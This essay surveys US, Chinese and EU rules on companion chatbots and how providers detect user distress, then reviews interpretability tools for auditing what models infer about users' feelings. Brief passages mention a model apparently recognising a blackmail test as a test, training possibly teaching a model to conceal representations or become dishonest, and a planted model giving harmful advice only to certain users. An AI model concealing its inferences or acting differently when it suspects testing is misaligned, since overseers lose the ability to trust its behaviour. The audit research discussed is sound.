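California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers chatbots that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Since the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, a general assistant might qualify even if its maker never advertised it as a companion. Bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help don't qualify.

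Under SB 243, operators may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". Sadness, panic or desperation alone does not require a referral, so the eviction message would not trigger one.

People can express suicidal thoughts without using any of the obvious words, for example by writing that their family won't have to worry about them much longer. A search for certain phrases could miss such a remark, because recognising it requires inferring what the person means. SB 243 doesn't specify whether an indirect remark counts as expressing suicidal ideation, so it's unclear whether a phrase search would satisfy the requirement.

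The law comes close to prescribing a method by requiring operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't define those methods. The phrase appears in the section on annual reports, so an operator could argue that it governs how to count cases, not how to detect them during a conversation.

Those reports begin in July 2027 and must contain no personal information. Operators will have to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required operators to report how many times they detected suicidal ideation and to undergo regular independent audits. The referral count will be hard to interpret, because an operator could report few referrals if few of its users were suicidal or if its detector missed most of those who were.

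New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. Its central provision, the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), requires operators to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm that a user expresses. The law does not prescribe a method, but operators must refer the user to a crisis service when they detect either.

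*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines "emotional recognition algorithms" as AI that interprets emotional signals in text, audio or video, and it mentions sentiment analysis by name. New York's definition therefore covers text, unlike the EU's. But the law uses the term only to help describe what an AI companion may be made of, and no duty depends on whether a company uses such an algorithm.

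This law counts a chatbot as an AI companion only if it also remembers earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that asks how users feel only when they raise the subject may therefore escape the duty to detect suicidal ideation. That is an odd result, because users could tell it about suicidal thoughts just as often.

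### A New York law that limits noticing

New York's newer law, S9051B (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026), treats the same unprompted questions as a danger to children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It doesn't require operators to detect distress. It bans them from offering minors twelve kinds of feature, and they can't offer those features to adults either until they have used an approved method to establish that the adults aren't minors.

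Two of these bans could stop a chatbot from following up on a child's distress. The first bars unprompted questions or content about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. The second bars the chatbot from using information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. These bans cover far more systems than the older law, applying to almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, with narrow exceptions for business uses.

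Suppose a 15-year-old mentions self-harm on Monday evening and on Tuesday asks for help with an essay about a poem. The older law probably requires a referral on Monday. On Tuesday, the newer law, S9051B, seems to forbid the chatbot from asking whether the student is feeling better, because the question is unprompted and relies on a previous session. S9051B states that it does not supersede the older law, so an operator could still refer the student if the essay request itself expressed suicidal thoughts. But a detector that looked for a decline in mood over several weeks would be risky to use, because it would depend on information that S9051B bars the chatbot from using.

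*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats a less dramatic example from the Future of Privacy Forum. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts, the ban might prevent the chatbot from taking the allergy into account. The lawmakers presumably didn't intend this. They wanted to stop chatbots from using what children confide to build attachment, but the ban has no exception for using it to keep a child safe.

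Operators face civil penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation of the ban. A Future of Privacy Forum analyst told the Associated Press that several categories are broadly worded or undefined (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A cautious company might respond by making its chatbot say as little as possible about feelings.

### The pattern across twelve states

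*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that twelve states had passed by September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

All twelve laws require a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm and referring the user to help. Several also cover severe emotional crises, violence towards others or eating disorders. To detect a severe emotional crisis, an operator has to judge how bad the user feels, so the laws that cover such crises are much closer to China's.

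Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require operators to escalate their response when the signs are severe or keep recurring. Oregon's law calls for clinical best practices in deciding how the chatbot responds if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Tobey and colleagues say the only other reference to clinical practice, even indirect, is Hawaii's phrase "evidence-based methods", but California's statute also contains that phrase. Neither phrase specifies which detector an operator should use or how accurate it must be.

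Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compared the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws. According to Xin, US law leaves people to choose their own relationships with chatbots and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to shape the relationship itself. That is a fair description of SB 243 and New York's first law, but it fits S9051B badly, because a ban on flattery and simulated emotion strongly shapes the relationship, at least for children.

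### How providers look for distress

A company could comply with most of these laws using software separate from the chatbot, such as a classifier that scores each message and triggers a referral when the score passes a threshold. It could also train the chatbot to recognise distress and respond well, or use a probe to detect distress from the chatbot's activations. The statutes in China, California and New York allow any of these methods, and none requires the chatbot itself to have an internal model of the user's feelings.

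OpenAI has combined several methods for handling users' distress. In September 2025, it was starting to send some conversations to a slower reasoning model when it detected signs of acute distress, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It had already acknowledged, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. In October, it said in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to train ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards professional care.

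The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the share of responses that followed the company's guidelines rose from 77% to 91% for suicide-related prompts and from 27% to 92% for psychosis-related prompts. These percentages measure how the model replied to test prompts, not what share of real users in crisis OpenAI identifies.

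OpenAI, which then had more than 800 million weekly users, also published estimates of how many show signs of crisis. According to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, about 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent in a given week. About 0.07%, or 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Dataconomy reports that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which is roughly what the Chinese rules on dependence cover.

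These estimates are based on what people typed, so they omit suicidal people who wrote about something else. They also depend on how OpenAI distinguished explicit indicators from ambiguous remarks.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a company screens one million users in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, show explicit signs of suicidal intent. Its detector flags 90% of those users (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Both accuracy figures are invented, but they would be respectable for a system that reads ordinary conversation.

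| | Signs of suicidal intent | No such signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The share of flags that are correct is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

which here is 1,350 / 11,335, or about 12%. Roughly seven people receive a false alarm for each person the detector correctly identifies. The detector is wrong about only 1% of the people without signs of suicidal intent, but there are 666 times as many of them.

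Catching more of the people in danger would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. Even with 99% sensitivity, it would be about 13%. Raising specificity to 99.9% would help far more, bringing the share to 57%. OpenAI must have achieved at least that specificity when it estimated prevalence, or corrected for its errors, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of users can't produce a total of 0.15%.

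False alarms also build up over time. If each user had an independent 1% chance of a false flag every week, about 41% of them would receive at least one in a year (1 − 0.99^52). In reality the errors would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime novelists and nurses, so a smaller share of users would be flagged, but those users would be flagged more often.

How much false flags matter depends on what the chatbot does next. If it only adds a helpline number to an otherwise useful answer, sending seven unnecessary messages to reach one person in danger seems reasonable. But these messages can also do harm. *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, describes hotline prompts that interrupted clearly autobiographical conversations and made the user angrier and more distressed. This is one anecdote, but an automatic message may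 well make someone describing an old crisis feel dismissed.

A provider would need a much stricter threshold for contacting a user's relatives than for changing the chatbot's tone, and would miss more people who need help as a result. If only 12% of flags were correct, a provider that contacted a relative after every flag would needlessly alarm about seven families for each one it alerted with cause. It might also reveal a private conversation to someone the user fears. China's Article 13 reduces these risks by reserving contact for users who *clearly* show that they are in danger or face a major loss. For extreme emotions, it calls only for calming words. The escalation rules in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon follow a similar principle.

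Human review would remove many of the errors, but in the example, staff would have to read the private messages of 11,335 people a week, 9,985 of whom would have shown no sign of suicidal intent. A second automatic check would be less intrusive. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, 92% of the remaining flags would be correct, though the number of missed users would rise from 150 to 285. But the two classifiers would probably make some of the same mistakes. For example, a line from a bleak song could fool both.

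A company also has to examine what all one million users write to find the 1,500. If it saves the flags, it will have records suggesting that nearly 10,000 people were suicidal, though nothing they wrote supported that.

### Operating in both China and Europe

A company that offers the same companion app in China and the EU has to look for distress in its users in China, but under the GDPR it can collect no more personal data from its users in the EU than it needs. It can't use the Chinese duty to justify its European processing, because only legal obligations under EU or member-state law count under Article 6(3) of the GDPR.

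The two sets of rules seldom apply to the same user. The Measures cover services for the public in China and probably don't extend to offshore providers, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Most companies could therefore offer a separate version of the app under each set of rules. This is harder for a Chinese subsidiary whose European parent runs the model, because the GDPR also covers processing connected with an EU establishment, even when the users are elsewhere.

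An app can score a message for distress, adjust its reply and discard the score, which would do much to satisfy both legal systems. China's rule also requires providers to protect privacy while they identify risks. Removing the distress representation from a model used in both markets could weaken crisis detection in each.

Dependence is harder to recognise because it develops over weeks and can't be identified from one message. Keeping a history of each user's moods would be hard to defend in Europe. Counting the hours spent in the app would reveal less about the user and might be enough for the Chinese reminders, but it wouldn't distinguish a lonely user from one who enjoys long conversations.

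The sharpest conflict is over emergency contacts. China requires the app to ask every user for a guardian or emergency contact, so a service with a million users would hold details of up to a million other people. If OpenAI's estimate applied to those users, about 1,500 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal intent in a given week. A European regulator could reasonably ask why the company needed contacts for the rest. In Europe, the company could make the contact optional, as OpenAI planned to do with "trusted contacts". It could also keep only a count of how often the app had suggested a crisis service, the only case data California's reports will require.

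## Can anyone check what a model has inferred about a user's feelings?

A company that runs its own model can partly check what the model has inferred about a user's feelings. It can test whether the activations contain information about distress and, with more work, whether that information changes the replies. Almost everyone else can only compare how the chatbot answers people in different moods. Researchers have mostly tried the tools for reading activations on attributes such as gender and nationality, so it's uncertain how well those tools work for emotions.

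### Why asking isn't enough

The easiest check is to ask the chatbot, "How do you think I'm feeling?" But the chatbot makes a new inference to answer, which may have little to do with whatever influenced its previous reply. Martorell and Bianchi found that a question like this also changes the model's activations.

A model may also fail to report something its activations contain. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of finding out what Llama-3.1-70B inferred about the gender of people in real conversations. Asked directly, the model named the right gender 26% of the time in free text and 6% in multiple choice. A tool that read its activations was right 47% of the time. Missing information alone can't explain the 6%, which is far below chance. Training probably makes the model less likely to guess anyone's gender. The smaller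 Llama-3.1-8B did much better when asked, so direct questions may become less useful as models improve.

Mood is a less sensitive subject than gender, and a chatbot will usually give an opinion on a user's mood when asked. But that opinion is no more likely to match what shaped the chatbot's earlier reply.

### What follow-up answers reveal

Choi and colleagues at Transluce, the research lab whose decoder came up earlier, used a model's behaviour to infer what it assumes about its user. They call such an assumption, whether or not it is true, a revealed belief. If a user asks where to renew a driver's licence and the model recommends an office in Tokyo, the model is treating the user as someone who lives in Japan.

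To measure a revealed belief, the team adds a follow-up question to a conversation and samples several answers. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then chooses which value of the attribute each answer assumes, with the options in a different order each time. The strength of the belief in a value a is the average probability that this judge gives it:

p(a) = average over answers and option orders of p(judge chooses a)

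If the judge gives "Japan" an average probability of 0.9 on one answer and 0.7 on another, p(Japan) is 0.8. The team also measures this probability with no information about the user, because models have defaults. The default country is the United States.

The same method could work for feelings. After the eviction message, an auditor might repeatedly ask the chatbot to write the user's diary entry for that evening and count how many describe panic. But the result depends heavily on the question. When Choi and colleagues asked the Llama models for a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. Asking for a diary entry probably invites strong emotions in the same way, so the auditor would need to know how often the chatbot writes panicked entries for users who have revealed nothing.

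### Transluce's dataset and decoder

To train a decoder that reads such assumptions from activations, the team needed many examples in which a model clearly held one. They listed 80 user attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. For each value they generated background instructions that revealed it, such as "The user is a mother of 2 children", and for each attribute they generated questions whose answers should depend on it. They trained the decoder only on instruction-question pairs for which the model's answer showed the intended assumption more strongly than its default. This left about 79,000 of 399,000 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and about 110,000 of 422,000 for the 70B model.

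The decoder follows an existing method called LatentQA and starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers insert that model's activations into the copy in place of a row of dummy tokens, add a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and train the copy to answer correctly. They take activations only from the user's question, not from the background instructions, because the decoder could have read the attribute there.

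They then ran two tests. The first, called reading, measures whether the decoder's answer matches the model's revealed belief. They used PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who also filled in a survey about themselves. The decoder for the 8B model identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the model was asked. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on people's actual gender did.

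The 73% comes from a favourable set of conversations, though, because the team kept only those in which two requests, one for a Wikipedia-style infobox and one for an obituary, revealed the same gender. They couldn't find suitable requests for any other attribute, or for any attribute in the 70B model.

The second test, control, measures whether changing what the decoder reads also changes what the model does. The team adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland, then let the model continue from the altered activations. When the decoder read a single middle layer, changing its answer often left the model's behaviour unchanged. Changing the behaviour reliably required a decoder that read every layer. The single-layer decoder had scored about as well on reading, so a good reading score is weak evidence that a decoder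 has found the information the model uses.

As a further check, the team traced the model's computation to find small groups of neurons associated with France, India and South Korea. Increasing the activity of the 14 neurons for France made the model more likely to treat the user as French, and the decoder's answer changed accordingly, although the decoder had not been trained on such interventions. This is fairly strong evidence because the researchers had found the neurons without using the decoder.

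The attributes that Choi and colleagues name include age group, marital status, industry and how often someone exercises, but no emotional states. One test message, "I often feel anxious while shopping for clothes in person", does mention an emotion, but the researchers use it as a clue that the user is a woman. The decoder worked on several attributes it hadn't been trained on, so it might work on emotions too, but those attributes were stable traits, and a mood can change from one message to the next. Holmov and colleagues later included mood in their study and decoded a neutral mood for the default user, but not with high confidence. Transluce has released its data, decoders and code, so anyone with enough computing power could test whether the decoders can identify what Llama has inferred about a user's emotions.

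### Tracing an answer to concepts

A decoder of this kind is a language model and can guess. If an auditor asks whether the model takes the user to be desperate, the question already suggests an answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, another Transluce study, reduced this risk by passing the activations through a short list of concepts. An encoder scores 32,768 concepts at each token, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

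a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

Here a is the activation, W_enc and b produce the scores, and W_emb turns the surviving scores back into a list of numbers, a′. A decoder answers the auditor's question using only a′. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit the question.

The team first trained the two parts together on web text. The encoder read the activations for 16 tokens, and the decoder had to predict the next 16. The team then trained the decoder on Transluce's user data, leaving out gender and age for testing. When the first stage used enough web text, the decoder answered questions about gender and age roughly as accurately as a decoder that could read everything.

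The advantage is that an auditor can look up the concepts behind the decoder's answer. In one example, the model's stated reason for refusing a harmful request was the user's safety, but the decoder's answer cited legal liability, and concepts labelled with liability were active. If an auditor traced "the user is desperate" only to a concept for rent arrears, they would have good reason to suspect that the decoder had responded to the topic rather than the user's feelings.

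Tracing the model's concepts can also turn up unhelpful labels. In another example, the model had information that the user was male, and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. The relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". An automated process writes these labels from the text where each concept is most active, so a label is a guess about what the concept represents.

### Descriptions written from activations

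With the Transluce tools, an auditor has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a tool at Anthropic that needs no question. It consists of two modified copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The team measures accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

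FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score well without being true or even readable. To keep the text in plain English, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

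The tool has exposed a mistaken inference about a user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, which involved suicide and self-harm, it replied in Russian. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The model seemed to treat the user as a native Russian speaker on very little evidence. This led the team to faulty training data, in which translated questions were paired with untranslated answers.

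In that investigation, the training data confirmed what the descriptions suggested. Without such confirmation, readers can easily trust a fluent description too much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model is processing, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Descriptions tend to get the broad theme right but the details wrong. For a passage about Korean history, a description might name a source that the passage never mentions. Statements that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true.

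Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how much a description's details affect its fit to an activation. In all 320 comparisons, a description fitted its own activation better than a description from a different conversation did. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the original fitted better only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that small lead could be luck. The test covered one released autoencoder and treated the verbaliser's own description as true, which it may not have been. An auditor of emotional inferences would need to distinguish descriptions that differ by a single claim, such as "desperate about the eviction" and "ashamed about the eviction".

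Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this weakness comes from the method itself. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a nickname can pick out a person without describing them. They worry that a regulator will treat a description as testimony, or an omission as proof of innocence. The subtitle of Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", makes that misreading more likely.

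Researchers can reduce the errors somewhat. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training stage in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This substantially improved accuracy, though the descriptions became vague if the stage went on too long. But the other model could check only claims that can be verified from the text, and the text can't establish whether the audited model takes its user to be desperate.

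Their study also offers some of the best evidence that such descriptions contain more about a writer than the model itself reports. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of bloggers, the native language of essay writers and the period of old books, using 32 wordings of each question. With nearly every wording, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better still from the text alone. A stronger model is therefore the better tool for finding out what a message reveals about its writer, but its answer won't show what the audited model inferred.

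### Comparing replies to different moods

Even a true description of an activation may not help predict how the model will behave. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a conversation and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's response. The agent predicted no better with natural language autoencoders or two other tools for reading activations than with the conversation alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the response.

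Karvonen and colleagues got the right answers by making each edit and sampling new responses. An auditor can do the same with mood, using pairs of calm and desperate messages like those suggested earlier for a regulator. One message might be, "I've been unemployed for 18 months and just got an eviction notice. What are my options?" The other would be the same message with "I can't stop shaking" added. The auditor sends each message many times, in fresh conversations, and compares the answers for accuracy, warnings, sales offers and suggestions of help.

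The main difficulty is that changing a user's apparent mood requires changing some words, and small changes in wording can have large effects. In one case that Karvonen and colleagues found, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. A mood audit therefore needs a control pair in which the added sentence has no emotional content, to show how much the answers vary anyway. Attributing the same words to someone else also helps, as in "My neighbour can't stop shaking." If the chatbot offers a loan just as often, it is probably reacting to the words and not to the user's apparent state.

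The audit also has to be large. Suppose a lender's chatbot offers a loan in 10% of its answers to calm messages and 15% of its answers to desperate ones. The 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / n + 0.15 × 0.85 / n)

where n is the number of answers of each kind. With 200 of each, the margin is 6.5 points, so the auditor couldn't distinguish the five-point difference from chance. With 1,000 of each, it is 2.9 points. The formula assumes independent answers, so the thousand messages should describe many different situations. Sending one pair a thousand times would only show how the chatbot treats that pair.

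Cost is unlikely to prevent these checks. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on each investigation, which used 5 to 15 edits and 30 sampled responses to the original prompt. But an auditor must still judge which differences are bad, since a desperate user may well need shorter sentences and a helpline number. The auditor should decide which changes would count as harm before looking at the results.

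### A complete audit

An audit that combined these methods could test the claim that the lender's chatbot represents users as desperate when they seem desperate, and that this makes it more likely to offer them a loan. No one has published an audit like this for emotions. Each step of the audit would support only part of the claim.

| Step | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
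| 1. State the claim | Which results would confirm or contradict it | Whether a worse problem lies elsewhere |
| 2. Build a test set | How the tools perform on people and topics like these | How they perform on anyone else |
| 3. Measure the text-only floor | How much the words alone give away | Whether the model computes anything more |
| 4. Apply a probe or decoder | That desperation is readable from the activations | That the model uses it |
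| 5. Intervene on the activations | That what the auditor changed affects the replies | That it represents only the user's desperation |
| 6. Compare replies across moods | That apparent mood changes the replies users get | Which internal process is responsible |
| 7. Report | Whether others get the same result | Whether the next version behaves in the same way |

Building the test set takes the most work. Ideally, volunteers would write about real difficulties and say how they felt at the time, which none of the emotion studies described earlier asked people to do. Outside readers would then judge how each message sounds, and follow-up questions to the model would show what it has inferred. These three labels should be kept separate, because a probe that matches the volunteers' reports detects what people feel, one that matches the readers' judgments detects what the text expresses, and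 one that matches the model's answers detects what the model has inferred. Only the last bears directly on the claim. The set should also include messages that a probe relying on surface wording would misclassify, such as a novelist's draft or a cheerful account of a disaster.

For the fourth step, the auditor should take activations both from the user's message and from just before the reply, because in Claude the later position mixes the user's emotion with the tone of the coming answer. The tool also has to beat the floor on topics it wasn't trained on.

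In the fifth step, the auditor counts the loan offers after reducing the desperation reading, and again after a random change of the same size. The auditor should also record answers that ought to stay the same, such as the legal notice period for an eviction, because Holmov and colleagues found that steering one assumption often flips others. If loan offers fall and the legal answers stay the same, the claim is well supported. If everything changes, the intervention has probably damaged the model.

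The sixth step can succeed even if the fifth fails. An auditor might show that the chatbot offers more loans to desperate users without finding the representation responsible. The sixth result matters more to the person who takes out the loan and to most regulators.

A useful report would give the number of messages, the layers and token positions examined, the error rates for different groups of users, and the interventions that didn't work. It should also state the exact model version and any instructions the company adds to each conversation, since a change to either could alter the result.

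### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

If the audit finds no sign that the model represents desperation, the audit may have missed a representation that exists. The probe may have read the wrong token or the wrong layer. Picking the wrong layer is easy in a new model, because information about how pleasant an emotion is peaks at quite different depths in Apertus and Gemma. The model may also represent desperation in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

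Natural language autoencoders can miss even what a model states openly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude's responses in a blackmail test and checked whether the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude was treating the situation as a test. They found fewer signs of this than in the responses themselves, because 50 tokens out of several thousand seldom included the relevant passage. Descriptions for tokens right next to that passage didn't reveal it either.

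Examining every token isn't practical for long conversations, since the tool writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over many tokens before applying the tool. This helped when the information was present throughout a passage but hurt when it was concentrated at one point. The search for a standing record of mood in Claude suggests that a user's distress may be concentrated in this way, and averaging would then dilute it.

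Comparing replies can also miss behaviour that is rare or that depends on a clue the test messages don't include. If none of 300 desperate messages produces a loan offer, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 offers in a million similar conversations. (At 95% confidence, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of messages.) In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model gave harmful advice only to users with particular traits, and standard tests didn't detect it.

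An auditor can make a negative result more informative by training a copy of the chatbot to offer loans to desperate users, then running the same audit on the copy. The negative result on the real chatbot means very little if the audit misses the planted behaviour, and deserves only somewhat more weight if the audit finds it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the three tools that failed in their study had all been helpful in earlier tests with planted behaviours, so success on a planted problem may not carry over to one that arose naturally.

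### Who can look inside

Steps four and five require access to the model's activations. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, only the developer has that access by default. A company that rents such a model sees only the text going in and out, so the lender might not know what its own chatbot has inferred. Outside researchers need the developer's permission. A user can try a few paired messages, but can't see a display like the 2024 dashboard unless the provider builds one.

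Anyone who downloads an open model can record its activations, and Anthropic has released autoencoders for several popular open models. Companies usually adapt an open model before using it, but an auditor may not need to train a new autoencoder for the adapted version. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that an autoencoder made for one model also works on lightly retrained versions of it, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model tested.

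Regulators can demand more than researchers can. For high-risk systems, Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and its training and test data, where they need it for their work. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and other tests have proved insufficient. Documentation will seldom show what a model infers about feelings, because a provider that never looked for such inferences won't have documented them. Source code doesn't help much either, since the relevant information is in the model's trained parameters. Annex VII, however, lets an independent assessment body request the trained model and its parameters as a last resort. Some emotion recognition systems will need this kind of assessment before they go on sale.

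These powers rarely apply to text chatbots, which usually aren't high-risk. The lender's chatbot would be high-risk if the lender used it to judge people's creditworthiness, but probably not if the chatbot only offered loans.

The Act's rules on general-purpose models are more promising, since they apply to the underlying model whatever data it processes. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate such a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can request access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording doesn't mention activations, but it seems broad enough to cover them. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

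But the Commission can use Article 92 only to check whether a provider complies with the Act, after requests for information have proved insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. A systemic risk is roughly a large-scale danger from the most capable models. Representing a user's sadness doesn't in itself violate the Act. An investigation into large-scale manipulation would be a much better reason to ask for activations.

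Data protection authorities can sometimes check more directly. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, they can order a company to provide any information they need and can inspect the equipment it uses to process personal data, including typed messages. They may not have staff who could build and test a probe.

### The audit infers emotions too

To check whether a model infers users' emotions, an auditor has to build a tool designed to infer them. The model's activations may have contained information about a user's distress that nobody had read before the audit. The audit produces a tool that turns this information into a score, and may also produce a file of scores for real people.

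If such a probe runs in a finished voice assistant, even just for monitoring, the assistant may become an emotion recognition system under the AI Act. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which might cover a university's audit. A company's routine compliance checks are less likely to qualify.

An auditor can avoid most of the problem by using invented messages and consenting volunteers, keeping the probe out of the product, and publishing only totals. No customer then has to be scored without knowing it. The test is less realistic, though, because volunteers who know about the study may not write as they would if they were alone and facing eviction. An auditor who needs real conversations could run the probe where those conversations are already stored, keep only the combined results, and delete each person's score at once. The GDPR's requirements would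 still apply, even if the scores existed only briefly.

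## Can the inference be suppressed or removed?

A company can usually stop its chatbot from mentioning a user's feelings. Stopping the model from representing them is much harder, and no published experiment seems to have done so in a working chatbot. Most of the legal rules don't require this, because they depend on what a company does with an inferred emotion.

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to answer the eviction message without taking the writer's desperation into account. It has four options.

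1. Instruct the model, by adding a line such as "Do not mention or use the user's emotions" to every conversation.
2. Train the model, by rewarding replies that don't refer to the user's mood.
3. Steer the model, by subtracting a direction for desperation from its activations as it runs.
4. Erase the concept, by editing the activations so that a given class of probes can no longer read desperation from them.

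Instructions and training target what the model writes and may leave the representation unchanged. Steering and erasure change the activations, but the reply may still depend on desperation in some other way.

### Instructions and training

An instruction is easy to add, even for a company that rents its model. But a reply that doesn't mention the user's mood is poor evidence that the mood didn't influence it. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a model may not state the race it has inferred for a user, and *From Encoding to Generation* reports something similar for emotion. While the model wrote its reply, its attention steps continued to favour the emotional parts of the user's message, although the reply didn't necessarily express the same emotion.

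Asking a model to think again may not help much. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered the emotion-like states of small models playing bargaining and cooperation games. They then used a simple word-based classifier to flag suspect reasoning and asked the model to reflect before deciding again. Across five models, this reduced the effect of steering on decisions by only 4% to 9%. The experiment concerned the model's own state, so it is at best a rough guide to how well a model could disregard a user's emotions.

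Training changes a model more deeply than an instruction does, but Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express emotions may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to conceal them. They add that the model could then become secretive or dishonest in other ways. Their study offers some evidence that the representations would survive. Claude's training as a chatbot changed which emotions were active, but the emotion vectors behaved much the same before and after. The study didn't test whether a model would learn concealment or broader dishonesty, though both are reasonable worries.

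The warning is about the model's own emotions, but it also applies fairly well to the user's. If the lender trained its chatbot never to comment on desperation, the chatbot might still offer loans to desperate people. The user would then lose a clue, because a person can at least object to "You sound desperate, so here is an offer". It would be safer to penalise the difference in treatment. During training, the lender could send the chatbot pairs of messages, one calm and one desperate, and penalise it whenever it made an offer only in response to the desperate one.

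### Projection, step by step

Basic steering subtracts the same amount of a direction from every activation. Projection subtracts exactly as much as each activation contains:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Here h is the activation and u is the direction for desperation, scaled to length 1. The dot product h·u is the reading for desperation. If h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Projection subtracts 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.2, 1.6), which leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new reading is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

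Steering with a fixed strength of 3 would instead have lowered the reading from 2.0 to −1.0, and a calm message's reading from 0 to −3.0. The model might then treat both writers as unusually calm.

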